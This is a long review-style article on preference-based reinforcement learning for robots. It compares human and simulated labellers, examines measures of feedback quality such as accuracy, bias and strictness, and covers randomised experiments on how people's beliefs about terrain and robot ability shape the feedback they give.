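Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared a perfect simulated teacher with a far larger group of human labellers, 2,033 people who gave about 280,000 judgements. The tasks were standing, walking and running with a simulated two-legged robot, the walker. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with ten rounds of feedback between steps 10,000 and 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, choosing either clip, a tie or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The reward model then learned from a random 100 of the usable pairs.

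Metcalf and colleagues scored the policies by normalised return, averaged over a period of training. At each point, the policy trained on the task reward had trained for the same number of steps as the policy being scored.

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of feedback only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
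| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first two rows come from a separate test in which people and the simulated teacher labelled the same pairs, and each policy then trained for 20,000 steps. In the full training runs, the policies diverged after the first round, so the two teachers labelled different behaviour from then on.

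Human labels did better in the first test. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to people's willingness to call a tie. The simulated teacher never did so, however small the difference in reward. Early clips show mostly random movement, and a forced choice between two clips that show nothing useful may teach the reward model to value accidental movement. In *B-Pref*, too, a teacher who declared ties was more useful than a perfect one on the harder walking task.

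The robot could have scored 1.01 for running without being able to run, because the standard of comparison was low. The policy trained on the task reward had also had very little training, and running takes longer to learn than standing. This also weakens Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion that policies can perform similarly without strong agreement between the labels. Running had the smallest gap in score, although human and simulated labels matched on only 58% of its first-round pairs, compared with 75% for walking and 71% for standing. The conclusion may be true, but if neither policy could run yet, there was little room for a gap. Every human tie counts as a mismatch because the simulated teacher never declares ties, so the match rates also exaggerate the disagreement.

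### Why the human-trained policies fell behind

After the last round of feedback, simulated labels gave better policies on all three tasks, with the largest gap on standing. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to tell nearly correct behaviours apart. Once the robot can more or less stand, two clips may look equally good to a person, while the simulated teacher can still rank them by a tiny difference in reward. Human labels would then give the reward model little information about how to make the final improvements.

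The walking results support this reading. People's labels matched the simulated teacher's less often in the last two rounds, roughly when the two policies began to diverge. But people agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. On the standing task, labellers steadily gave fewer ties and more clear preferences, and their labels matched the simulated teacher's slightly more often. Metcalf and colleagues suggest at one point that choosing gets easier over training, which is hard to reconcile with their main explanation.

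Both could be true if most late pairs contain one good attempt and one bad one, because people would then agree more often overall even if they still could not rank two good attempts. Testing this would require separating the late pairs with two good attempts from the rest, but the paper's averages combine them.

Filtering the labels by agreement seems an obvious remedy, but it didn't help. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement among labellers, the 100 with the least, and a random 100:

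| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

A likely reason is that people agree most about obvious pairs. A reward model can learn obvious distinctions from a few examples, and filtering removes the closer comparisons it needs to learn finer ones. Also, only about 30 pairs reached moderate agreement, so the top 100 included many that did not. With only 173 usable pairs, the top and bottom 100 had 27 pairs in common. The test used only the first round, so filtering might still help in the late rounds, where human labels fell behind.

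### A low score or a different wish

These studies mostly take a policy trained on human labels and score it by a reward that the labellers did not write. A lower score may mean that the labellers gave poor feedback or that they wanted different behaviour. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) defends this scoring on the grounds that the labellers' instructions closely match the task reward. For a one-legged hopping robot, both favour speed and stability. If the instructions and the reward do match, the score measures how well the labellers conveyed the objective they were assigned.

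Metcalf and colleagues' walking example shows that a match may guarantee little. The robot learned to walk from human labels, but both its feet leave the ground, so it is actually running. In the running example, it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground, and the researchers note that the two behaviours may technically be swapped.

The walking reward explains why a run can score well. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, give it as

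$$R = R_{\text{stand}} \times \frac{5\min(\max(v, 0), 1) + 1}{6}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $R_{\text{stand}}$ is 1 for a robot that is upright and at full height. Such a robot earns 0.17 per step for standing still, 0.58 for walking at half a metre per second and 1 for walking at one metre per second. It also earns 1 for running at three metres per second. The reward therefore cannot distinguish a run from a brisk walk, and it ranks both above a slow walk.

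The instructions did not exclude running either. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who told contractors to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and then at how high it was. The policy may have followed both the instructions and the reward without doing what most people mean by "walk", and a perfect score would not have revealed this.

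A different understanding of the task could also lower the score. The standing term in the same formula is

$$R_{\text{stand}} = \frac{3h + u}{4}$$

where $u$ is 1 for an upright torso and $h$ is 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres high, falling to 0.56 at 0.9 metres. A robot that crouches at 0.9 metres with its torso upright therefore scores 0.67, not far from the 0.61 that human labels achieved on standing. A labeller could reasonably accept that crouch as standing. The scores alone cannot show whether this happened, since a robot that sometimes fell over could have the same average.

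Researchers interpret such disagreements in opposite ways. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) counts a human label as noise whenever it contradicts the task reward. It reports noise rates of 60% and 55% on two sets of human preferences about a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and attributes its method's limited performance there to the quality of the labels. But someone choosing at random would contradict the reward only about half the time, so carelessness alone should not push the rate well above 50%. Unless the sample was small or the data was faulty, it seems at least as likely that people were judging by a different standard from the reward.

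Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, blame the reward instead. Their hand-written reward for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, which they take as evidence that such rewards miss qualities people care about. They still use that reward to measure their main result. Their method reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on the reward, compared with 55.2% for an older method. That comparison shows which method better recovers the hand-written reward, but it is weak evidence about which one flies the way people want.

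In Cao and colleagues' study, people sometimes knowingly overruled the task reward. Their method adds a learned correction to a rough reward available before training. Five volunteers labelled clips of a robot arm opening a window, on an interface that showed each clip's total reward. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. They could see the totals, so these choices are unlikely to have been mistakes. However, Cao and colleagues do not report how often this happened across all the queries, and showing the totals probably biased other answers towards the task reward. They scored the final policies by whether the window opened, which is harder to dispute than the total reward but does not measure how the arm moved.

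In the user study from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated individual movements. Policies trained on their ratings performed almost as well as policies trained on simulated ratings. But people often gave different ratings to movements with similar task rewards, which suggests they cared about something the task reward doesn't measure.

People may also want exactly what the task reward describes and still disagree with the simulated teacher. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* proposes that people compare clips by how far each departs from the best possible decisions, rather than by total reward, as is usually assumed. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so a simulated teacher labels them a tie,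 but most people would prefer the first clip, and it would be wrong to count that answer as an error.

The score alone cannot separate these explanations. In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a between-subjects study with 18 users to compare how human and simulated teachers choose, and how the agents they train behave. Comparing behaviour is sensible, although a study of this size can detect only large differences. Researchers could also show new people the finished behaviour of both policies, without telling them which labels produced it, and ask which policy does the task better. If they preferred the policy with the lower task reward, the problem would be the reward rather than the labels.

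### Simulated labels for development and for final claims

Simulated labels are easiest to justify during development, when researchers have to try many versions of an algorithm and cannot collect human labels for each one. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated labels to develop algorithms and test their components. Results from *Uni-RLHF* (2024) are consistent with this conclusion. The benchmark trained the same algorithms on crowd-sourced and simulated labels, and the crowd-sourced labels gave competitive task scores in most environments.

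But a developer mainly needs to know which algorithm is better, and similar scores for one algorithm do not show that a ranking will carry over to people. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) tested this more directly. Its method, SDP, pre-trains the reward model on poor behaviour, usually from a robot acting at random, all labelled with the lowest possible reward. With simulated teachers, adding SDP to four algorithms on nine tasks significantly improved either the final score or learning over the whole run in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse.

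They then recruited 16 people to teach both PEBBLE and PEBBLE with SDP. Seven people taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 queries per run, and 12 taught a cart to balance a pole, using 48; three people did both tasks. PEBBLE with SDP again did significantly better than PEBBLE alone on each task by at least one of the two measures, and on the cart task it performed about as well with human teachers as with simulated ones. Each participant taught both algorithms, so the comparison was within subjects, although the paper calls it a between-subjects design.

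This is good evidence that the ranking carried over from simulated to human labels, though the tasks made this easy because the detailed instructions left little room for personal preferences. Participants were asked to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, and to treat spinning in full circles as usually worse than barely moving.

Basing simulated teachers on data from people can also improve them. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied interventions, in which a person takes control of the robot during training. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and built a simulated supervisor that usually steps in when progress stalls. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. Two other simulated supervisors, one that reacted to single poor actions and one that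 intervened at random, matched the human ranking less well. The perfect match is unlikely to be chance, since a random ordering of six algorithms would produce it only once in 720 tries. However, the researchers tuned the supervisor on human data, and it is not yet known whether the match would hold for new tasks or for preference queries.

Simulated labels are a much weaker basis for final claims about how well people can teach a robot what they want. The standing walker scored 0.96 with simulated labels but 0.61 with human labels. The lower score may reflect poor feedback, in which case the simulated test was too optimistic, or it may reflect the labellers' different idea of standing, in which case 0.96 measures success at something they didn't ask for.

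Adding random errors to simulated labels does not solve this, and can make the test too pessimistic. When Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the simulated labels for a button-pressing task, an existing algorithm succeeded only 16% of the time, and with 15% reversed, only 2%. In the first round of the walker study, people's labels differed from the simulated teacher's on 25% to 42% of pairs, but the resulting policies scored at least as well. The tasks and algorithms differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But many of the human labels that differed from the simulated ones were ties, which random reversals do not reproduce.

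Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models and purely theoretical papers. Fewer than half tested their algorithm with human teachers other than the authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts.

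## Measuring the feedback that people give

The studies in the previous section judged people's labels mainly by the policies trained on them. Researchers can also examine the feedback itself. Feedback quality is how well a person's feedback conveys to the learning algorithm what that person wants. Measuring it could help explain why a policy trained on human labels scores badly and help developers build simulated teachers that behave more like people.

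Few researchers measure the feedback that people give. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to a robot. Eight counted how much feedback people gave, but only two checked whether it was correct, and one looked at its timing.

Feedback is hard to measure partly because researchers must decide what makes it good. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) drew seven qualities from a survey of 141 papers. For the person, feedback should be expressive and easy to give. For the software that collects it, it should have a known level of uncertainty and depend little on context. For the learning algorithm, it should be consistent, unbiased and informative. Consistency is fairly easy to check,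 because a researcher can ask the same question twice. Bias is harder to check, because the researcher needs a correct answer to compare with, and there isn't one when the person is the only source of reward.

### Five attributes of a teacher

*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) defines five attributes to describe a teacher, meaning a person who praises or criticises a robot's individual actions. It uses an optimal policy to judge whether the teacher's feedback is correct, and counts an action as optimal if a fully trained policy would have chosen it.

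| Attribute | What it describes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the person responds | Actions that received feedback, divided by $N$ |
| Delay | How long the person takes to respond | Average time from the start of the latest action to the response |
| Strictness | How unwilling the person is to accept second-best actions | Based on the ranks of the praised and criticised actions |
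| Bias | Whether the person leans towards praise or criticism | Based on the numbers of praised and optimal actions |
| Accuracy | How well the feedback reflects the robot's performance | Actions that received correct feedback, divided by $N$ |

Feedback is correct if the person praises an optimal action or criticises any other. The formula for bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{praised actions}}{N} - \frac{\text{optimal actions}}{N}\right)$$

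so 0.5 is neutral and higher values mean more praise than the robot earned.

Suppose a robot takes ten actions, six of them optimal, and a person responds like this:

| | Optimal | Not optimal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Criticised | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The frequency is 8/10 = 0.8. Six actions received correct feedback (four deserved praise and two deserved criticism), so the accuracy is 0.6. The bias is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.45, a slight lean towards criticism.

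Accuracy and bias depend heavily on how silence is counted. The person was right in six of their eight responses, or 75%, but the accuracy formula treats the two ignored actions as failures, so accuracy can never exceed frequency. Leaving out the ignored actions changes the direction of the bias. Praise made up five of the eight responses, or 0.625, and putting that share into the bias formula gives 0.51, a slight lean towards praise.

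Strictness uses a ranking of all the actions available to the robot, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

$$\text{strictness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{mean rank of praised actions} + 1 - \text{mean rank of criticised actions}\right)$$

Despite its name, this formula seems to measure how well a person separates good actions from bad ones more than how demanding they are. Suppose a robot has five possible actions, ranked 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and takes each equally often. A severe teacher who praises only the best action and criticises the other four scores 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 0.375) = 0.81. A very lenient teacher who criticises only the worst action and praises the other four also scores 0.5 × (0.625 + 1 − 0) = 0.81. Someone who responds at random scores about 0.5.

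### How each attribute affects learning

Simulated teachers rarely vary in these ways. Huang and colleagues surveyed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback, 13 from recent robotics conferences and five that introduced influential algorithms. Thirteen of the 18 used a simulated teacher, and three of those involved no human teachers. Most of the simulated teachers made no mistakes and answered immediately, although 11 of the 18 papers acknowledged that people give feedback differently. The sample is small and the researchers picked part of it by hand, but the findings are consistent with Muslimani and Taylor's larger survey.

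Huang and colleagues altered a perfect simulated teacher one attribute at a time to see which differences matter. The learner was a simulated taxi that had to pick up and drop off a passenger on a small grid. It combined ordinary reinforcement learning with TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a teacher's approval. Each setting had five training runs of 2,000 episodes.

Less frequent, slower or less accurate feedback made the taxi learn more slowly. Leniency did the most damage, and as the teacher accepted lower-ranked actions, performance fell until the taxi could not learn the task at all. (Strictness in the simulation was a cut-off on an action's rank, so this result does not depend on the formula above.) This is probably because a lenient teacher makes the same error every time. Random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of episodes, but a teacher who always praises the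 second-best action as much as the best never teaches the taxi to prefer the best one.

Bias had surprisingly little effect unless the teacher never criticised anything. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the grid was small and training was long. Bias did matter more in the first 250 episodes. Few people would sit through 2,000 episodes, so the early results may be more relevant to a real robot.

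### What people do and what they think they do

Huang and colleagues then measured the five attributes in people. They analysed data from 22 participants, most with little or no experience of robots, who watched a robot arm try to put a plastic cup over a small ball-shaped robot. Participants watched ten attempts, replayed from five recordings, and pressed one button for praise and another for criticism. Afterwards they watched a simulated teacher respond to the same task and moved sliders until its feedback matched the way they thought they had given their own.

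About half of the participants did not respond to some actions, and all of them responded with some delay. People varied more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in strictness and bias. Around 90% leaned slightly towards praise, a fairly robust finding because the bias formula counts silence against praise. Strictness was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, which Huang and colleagues read as leniency. They suggest that people may see several good ways to do a task, or may want to be kind to the robot. But someone giving feedback at random would score 0.5, so people may also have had trouble telling good actions from poor ones.

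Participants judged their own bias well, with a correlation of 0.63 (p = 0.002) between the bias they reported and the bias in their actual feedback. Their reports of accuracy (0.33), delay (−0.15) and strictness (−0.01) did not correlate significantly with their actual feedback. Seven people reported a delay of a hundredth of a second or less, which is faster than anyone can react, and eight reported an accuracy of 99% or more.

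People may still have some idea of how accurate they are, despite these results. With 22 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily go undetected. The measures of delay and strictness are also flawed. Delay is measured from the start of the latest action, so a slow response to one movement counts as a quick response to the next. If the strictness formula doesn't distinguish severe teachers from lenient ones, people's own estimates would be unlikely to match its results.

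A single number per person also hides how their feedback changes over time. One participant tolerated failed catches at first to let the robot explore, then criticised more to push it to catch faster.

### Who is teaching, and which robot

If feedback varies so much between people, it would be useful to predict who gives which kind. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 46 passers-by at a stand in the atrium of a university building. Participants answered a questionnaire about their education, personality, trust in robots, and experience with robots and teaching. They then watched simulated robots of varying skill assemble nuts and prepare coffee. The robot paused every 30 steps for a rating, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", which produced 4,655 ratings in total.

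The researchers compared the ratings with a reward function learned from expert demonstrations and found a correlation of 0.56. When they sorted both into negative, neutral and positive, the average participant matched the reward 52% of the time and the best participant 75%. Someone choosing evenly at random among the three categories would match about a third of the time.

Participants with more robot experience tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), as did those with more education or a more relevant field of study (0.16). Fang and colleagues call any correlation above 0.1 notable, which is a low threshold. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, and it is not statistically significant if each of the 46 participants is treated as one data point. None of the characteristics had a notable correlation with response speed.

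The questionnaire appeared much more useful when Fang and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings. Using only the reward, the model predicted the exact rating 33% of the time. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 56%. When they removed neutral ratings and the model predicted only whether a rating was positive or negative, the answers raised accuracy from 79% to 87%. However, they split the data by rating instead of by person, so the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. Questionnaire answers can identify a person, which lets the model learn that a particular person rates harshly. The improvement therefore shows that individuals rate consistently and differently from each other, but not that the questionnaire can predict how a new person will rate.

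The robot's appearance might also affect the feedback people give. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) tested whether people are more lenient with a cute robot. Fourteen participants watched the same robot with two faces on a screen, one with large eyes set low and the other with small eyes set high. For each face, they praised or criticised four recorded attempts to move a soft toy, two successful and two not. They rated the large-eyed face significantly cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8 for the other.

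On average, participants gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism, and the other robot 1.71 times as much. The difference was not significant, even on the more lenient one-sided test (p = 0.061). The ratio also doesn't measure whether the extra praise was deserved, since a person could praise a cute robot more for its successes and still criticise every failure.

There is stronger evidence that a robot's competence changes how people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. Participants could push the arm towards a different hole whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the others.

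People held back necessary corrections more often with the incompetent robot and made unnecessary ones more often with the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and would interfere needlessly with an incompetent one. The accuracy of a person's feedback therefore varies with the robot's competence. An algorithm that treats silence as approval would be wrong most often when the robot performs badly, as it often does early in training.

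### Consistent scores that teach badly

Even careful, consistent feedback can be hard to learn from. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. A player has to find three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of these features. Every board in the study had exactly one solution.

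Everyone agreed on how to score successes, with correct selections receiving 9.9 on average, but people differed in how they gave partial credit for failures. Some counted how many of the three chosen cards belonged to the solution, and others counted how many features followed the rule. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula that weighted these two counts to each person's 34 scores. The formulas explained 84% of the variation in scores on average, so people applied fairly stable strategies. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both.

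The researchers then used each person's formula to score 10 million simulated selections and trained a neural network on the results. They tested each network by having it pick the solution on 1,000 new boards of eight cards. The networks found it 63% of the time on average, but individual results ranged from 3% to 100%. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time, since there are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight. Networks trained on scores from people who knew machine learning, AI or the game did not do significantly better.

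Both ways of scoring give full marks only to the solution, so the difference does not show that some participants were bad teachers. It may arise because the network can count matching features by looking at three cards, but has to find the solution before it can count solution cards. Another learning algorithm might learn better from different people. The quality of feedback therefore depends partly on the algorithm that receives it, and cannot be measured from the person alone.

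### Teaching quality in demonstrations

A person who gives demonstrations also decides which situations to show, so checking each demonstration separately is not enough. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measure the whole set by what the robot can do afterwards:

$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{\text{situations in the task that the robot can handle}}{\text{all situations in the task}} \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{efficacy}}{\text{number of demonstrations}}$$

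They also define three ways in which teaching can fail. An incorrect demonstration shows something other than the task. An ambiguous demonstration adds almost nothing to what the robot has already learned, usually because it is too similar to an earlier one. Undemonstrated states are situations that the robot still cannot handle when the teacher stops.

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze. The researchers then tested whether the arm could reach the goal from each of 140 starting points. Median efficiency was 7.6% when participants had no information about the robot's progress, and 13.4% when a display showed which starting points would succeed. The second figure is about 1.8 times the first, an increase of 76%, although the paper describes it as an improvement of about 180%.

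Efficiency alone can be misleading because teachers can score well by stopping early. Seven demonstrations that together cover 98% of the starting points have an efficiency of 0.14, and so does one demonstration that covers 14% of them.

The second experiment suggests that this happens in practice. Thirty-six workers at a plant nursery taught an arm to remove plants from any of 100 positions in a tray. They were split into four groups of nine, and each worker had three sessions. One group watched the robot attempt five widely spaced positions after every demonstration. This group had the highest efficiency, 23.5% compared with 12.8% to 15.3% for the others, and gave six ambiguous demonstrations compared with 39 to 54. But it left the most undemonstrated states, 827 in total, or about 31 positions per session compared with 18 to 23 for the other groups.

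Time probably explains much of this. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so five attempts took about two minutes of a 15-minute session. The group made better use of each demonstration, but its robots seem to have ended up able to do less of the job, which would matter more to a nursery that wanted its trays sorted.

### Accuracy and the person's own aims

The main objection to these measures is that the researchers decide what counts as correct, which is also the main objection to scoring policies by a task reward. In Huang and colleagues' study, feedback counts as accurate when it agrees with a policy trained to catch the ball in as few moves as possible, so a person with other aims is scored as inaccurate.

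People who share the policy's goal can also be scored as inaccurate. If the ball is ahead of the cup and to the left, going forward first may be just as quick as going left first. The trained policy picks one, and the formula counts praise for the other as an error. Huang and colleagues suggest that participants had low accuracy because they had their own criteria and objectives.

The objection is weaker when the researchers assign a clear goal. In Wang and colleagues' study, every shape belonged in the hole of its own colour, so a correction was either necessary or not. Measuring agreement with an optimal policy also makes sense for researchers who want to make a simulated teacher built from that policy more realistic. It becomes a problem when researchers treat all disagreement as error. Eggers and colleagues, for example, propose an algorithm that randomly turns some of a person's praise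 into criticism if the person has often praised actions that the task's reward function scores badly. If the robot had access to a reward function reliable enough to justify this, it would have little need for the person's feedback.

Other measures start from the person. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) ask teachers to state what they are trying to teach, and use a language model to match this to what the robot learned. This can reveal misleading feedback caused by false beliefs about how the robot learns. Their score is the share of learned concepts that the teacher did not intend, so 0 is a perfect match. In one of their examples, a teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors", but the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, but its formula gives 0, because the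 one concept the robot learned was intended. The formula leaves out anything the teacher wanted to convey but the robot failed to learn, which was the problem with the coffee cup and the laptop.

Coroiu and colleagues compared feedback with how safe people felt. In virtual reality, 44 participants sorted crates while a humanoid robot moved around them, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance. One group responded whenever they liked, and the other answered a prompt after every third delivery. The prompted group gave more feedback, 93% of it positive, compared with 78% in the other group. But unprompted feedback was a much better reflection of how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts may have encouraged approval because they appeared just after the robot completed a delivery. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback, which can happen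 when people choose whether to respond.

Measuring agreement between people doesn't require known correct answers either, but in Metcalf and colleagues' walker study, training on the labels that people agreed on most did not help.

These studies give good evidence that people respond late, skip actions, lean towards praise and apply different standards, but much less evidence about the robot behaviour that results. In the experiments by Huang, Fang, Eggers, Georgiou, Wang, Coroiu and their colleagues, the robot did not learn from participants while they taught it. It replayed recordings, followed a script or used a controller that ignored their feedback, so no participant saw what their own teaching would have produced or had a chance to adjust it. Accurate feedback can lead to bad behaviour if the reward model cannot represent what the person cares about. A lenient teacher may be happy with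 a robot that scores poorly, because they accept more ways of doing the task.

Sena and Howard's robots did learn from their teachers, so efficacy comes closest of these measures to testing the result. But the researchers set the conditions for success, such as avoiding the maze walls or gripping close enough to the plant. One limitation they list is that it is difficult to identify the task a user has in mind.

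## Experiments that change what teachers believe and see

Even a person with a clear goal can give misleading feedback if they are wrong about the world. For example, someone might keep steering a robot away from a short cut because they think the floor there is wet. If the floor is dry, an algorithm that assumes the person knows this will infer that they prefer long routes. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) point out that most reward learning methods assume, often implicitly, that people's beliefs are correct. They cite earlier work in which ignoring a person's false beliefs led an algorithm to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

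Researchers cannot separate the two explanations by observing feedback, because a preference for long routes and a belief that the floor is wet produce the same steering. Asking people what they believe only partly helps, because a cautious temperament could lead someone both to think the floor is wet and to choose a longer route. In a randomised experiment, the researcher gives everyone the same goal and tells only a randomly chosen group that the floor is wet. Cautious people then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a clear difference in feedback must come from the information.

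### The same goal on safe and slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues ran such an experiment with 211 people, nearly all from one university and aged 20 on average. Participants helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across a 6-by-12 grid with holes in it. They all had the same goal, to reach the cookie without falling, but each saw either a grassy or an icy landscape, chosen at random. They first rated how likely the elf was to slip on two routes, one beside the holes and one away from them, and drew some routes of their own.

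Participants then read one of two instructions, chosen by a second random draw. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described very slippery tiles that sloped towards the holes. Neither instruction included which route to choose, to reduce the risk that participants would simply obey. Participants again rated the risk of slipping, then gave three kinds of feedback in random order. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and intervened by placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan.

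The researchers had computed good routes for both kinds of ground, using the same reward: 10 points for the cookie, −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. On slippery ground, a step beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it, so a detour of several steps was worthwhile. On stable ground the detour was a waste. They scored each person's feedback by which kind of route it resembled:

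$$\text{feedback score} = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

Here $d_{\text{stable}}$ is the average distance between the participant's routes and those planned for stable ground, $d_{\text{slippery}}$ is the same for slippery ground, and 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone whose routes are 25 from the stable ones and 100 from the slippery ones scores 25, and someone with those distances swapped scores 100. The researchers then rescaled the scores into standard deviations.

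The instruction could change feedback by changing what people believed, or in some other way, such as by making them want to please the researchers. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect comes from the change in belief. It first estimates how much the instruction changes the belief ($a$), then how much feedback varies with the belief among people who read the same instruction ($b$). The product $a \times b$ is the indirect effect, and the rest of the instruction's effect is the direct effect.

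| Landscape | Instruction to belief ($a$) | Belief to feedback ($b$) | Indirect effect | 95% interval | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 | −0.547 to −0.149 | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean that the safe instruction lowered the rated risk and moved feedback towards the routes for stable ground. Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero. Belief accounts for about 56% of the instruction's total effect for grass and 33% for ice.

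Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the influence of belief is consistent across landscapes and kinds of feedback. They found no significant differences, but the interval for the difference between landscapes runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the effect on grass could be much larger. Their practical point seems safer. They saw no sign that switching from comparisons to corrections or interventions would solve the problem.

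The total effect of the instruction is the most secure result, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. The split between indirect and direct effects is less secure, because they measured beliefs instead of assigning them. Among people who read the same instruction, the more cautious may have both rated the risk higher and taken wider detours. Adjusting for the first ratings and routes reduces this problem but may not remove it. A single rating from 1 to 5 is also a coarse measure of belief, so some of the apparent direct effect may be due to belief. The warning may also have made a fall seem worse as well as more likely, which would be a change of goal. The researchers did not check how much participants minded a fall.

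The grid of holes is also far simpler than a robot's surroundings, and the instructions created drastic misconceptions, whereas real ones may be subtle. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not find out that they were wrong. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always help, since someone who thinks a move is dangerous may stop the robot before seeing that the move is safe. They did not train a reward function on the feedback, so the experiment does not show how much worse a robot would behave as a result.

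### Beliefs about what the robot can do

A person may understand the terrain perfectly and still misjudge the robot's abilities. Only a sure-footed robot should take the short route along a cliff. If the person assumes that the robot is sure-footed, they will prefer clips of the short route, and a clumsy robot that learns from those preferences may fall.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's preferences depend on what they think the robot is capable of. To test this, the researchers asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car, and used priming to change what participants believed about the car's abilities. Each person judged 15 pairs of clips, designed to make them think about how a learning car might behave in the same situations and what it might do after the clip ended. The researchers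 also asked which skills the car should learn in order to drive better, so that participants would think harder about its abilities.

Participants' beliefs about the car significantly affected their preferences, at least with clips designed to bring this out. The result doesn't show how far ordinary labellers' beliefs are from the truth, or how much that matters on ordinary queries.

Dandekar and colleagues infer from this that researchers could, in theory, bring people's preferences closer to what the robot can do. An obvious way to try this is to tell labellers about the robot's abilities, but those abilities change during training, so labellers would need updates.

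### Two models of what people compare

Beliefs about what happens next would matter little if people judged only what a clip shows. Most algorithms assume that they do. This is the partial-return model, which compares the summed rewards of the two clips. The regret model, from *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, compares their segment regret instead: how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. (This differs from the regret of a learned reward.) When actions have predictable results, the formula is

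$$\text{segment regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step of the clip and $V^*$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position.

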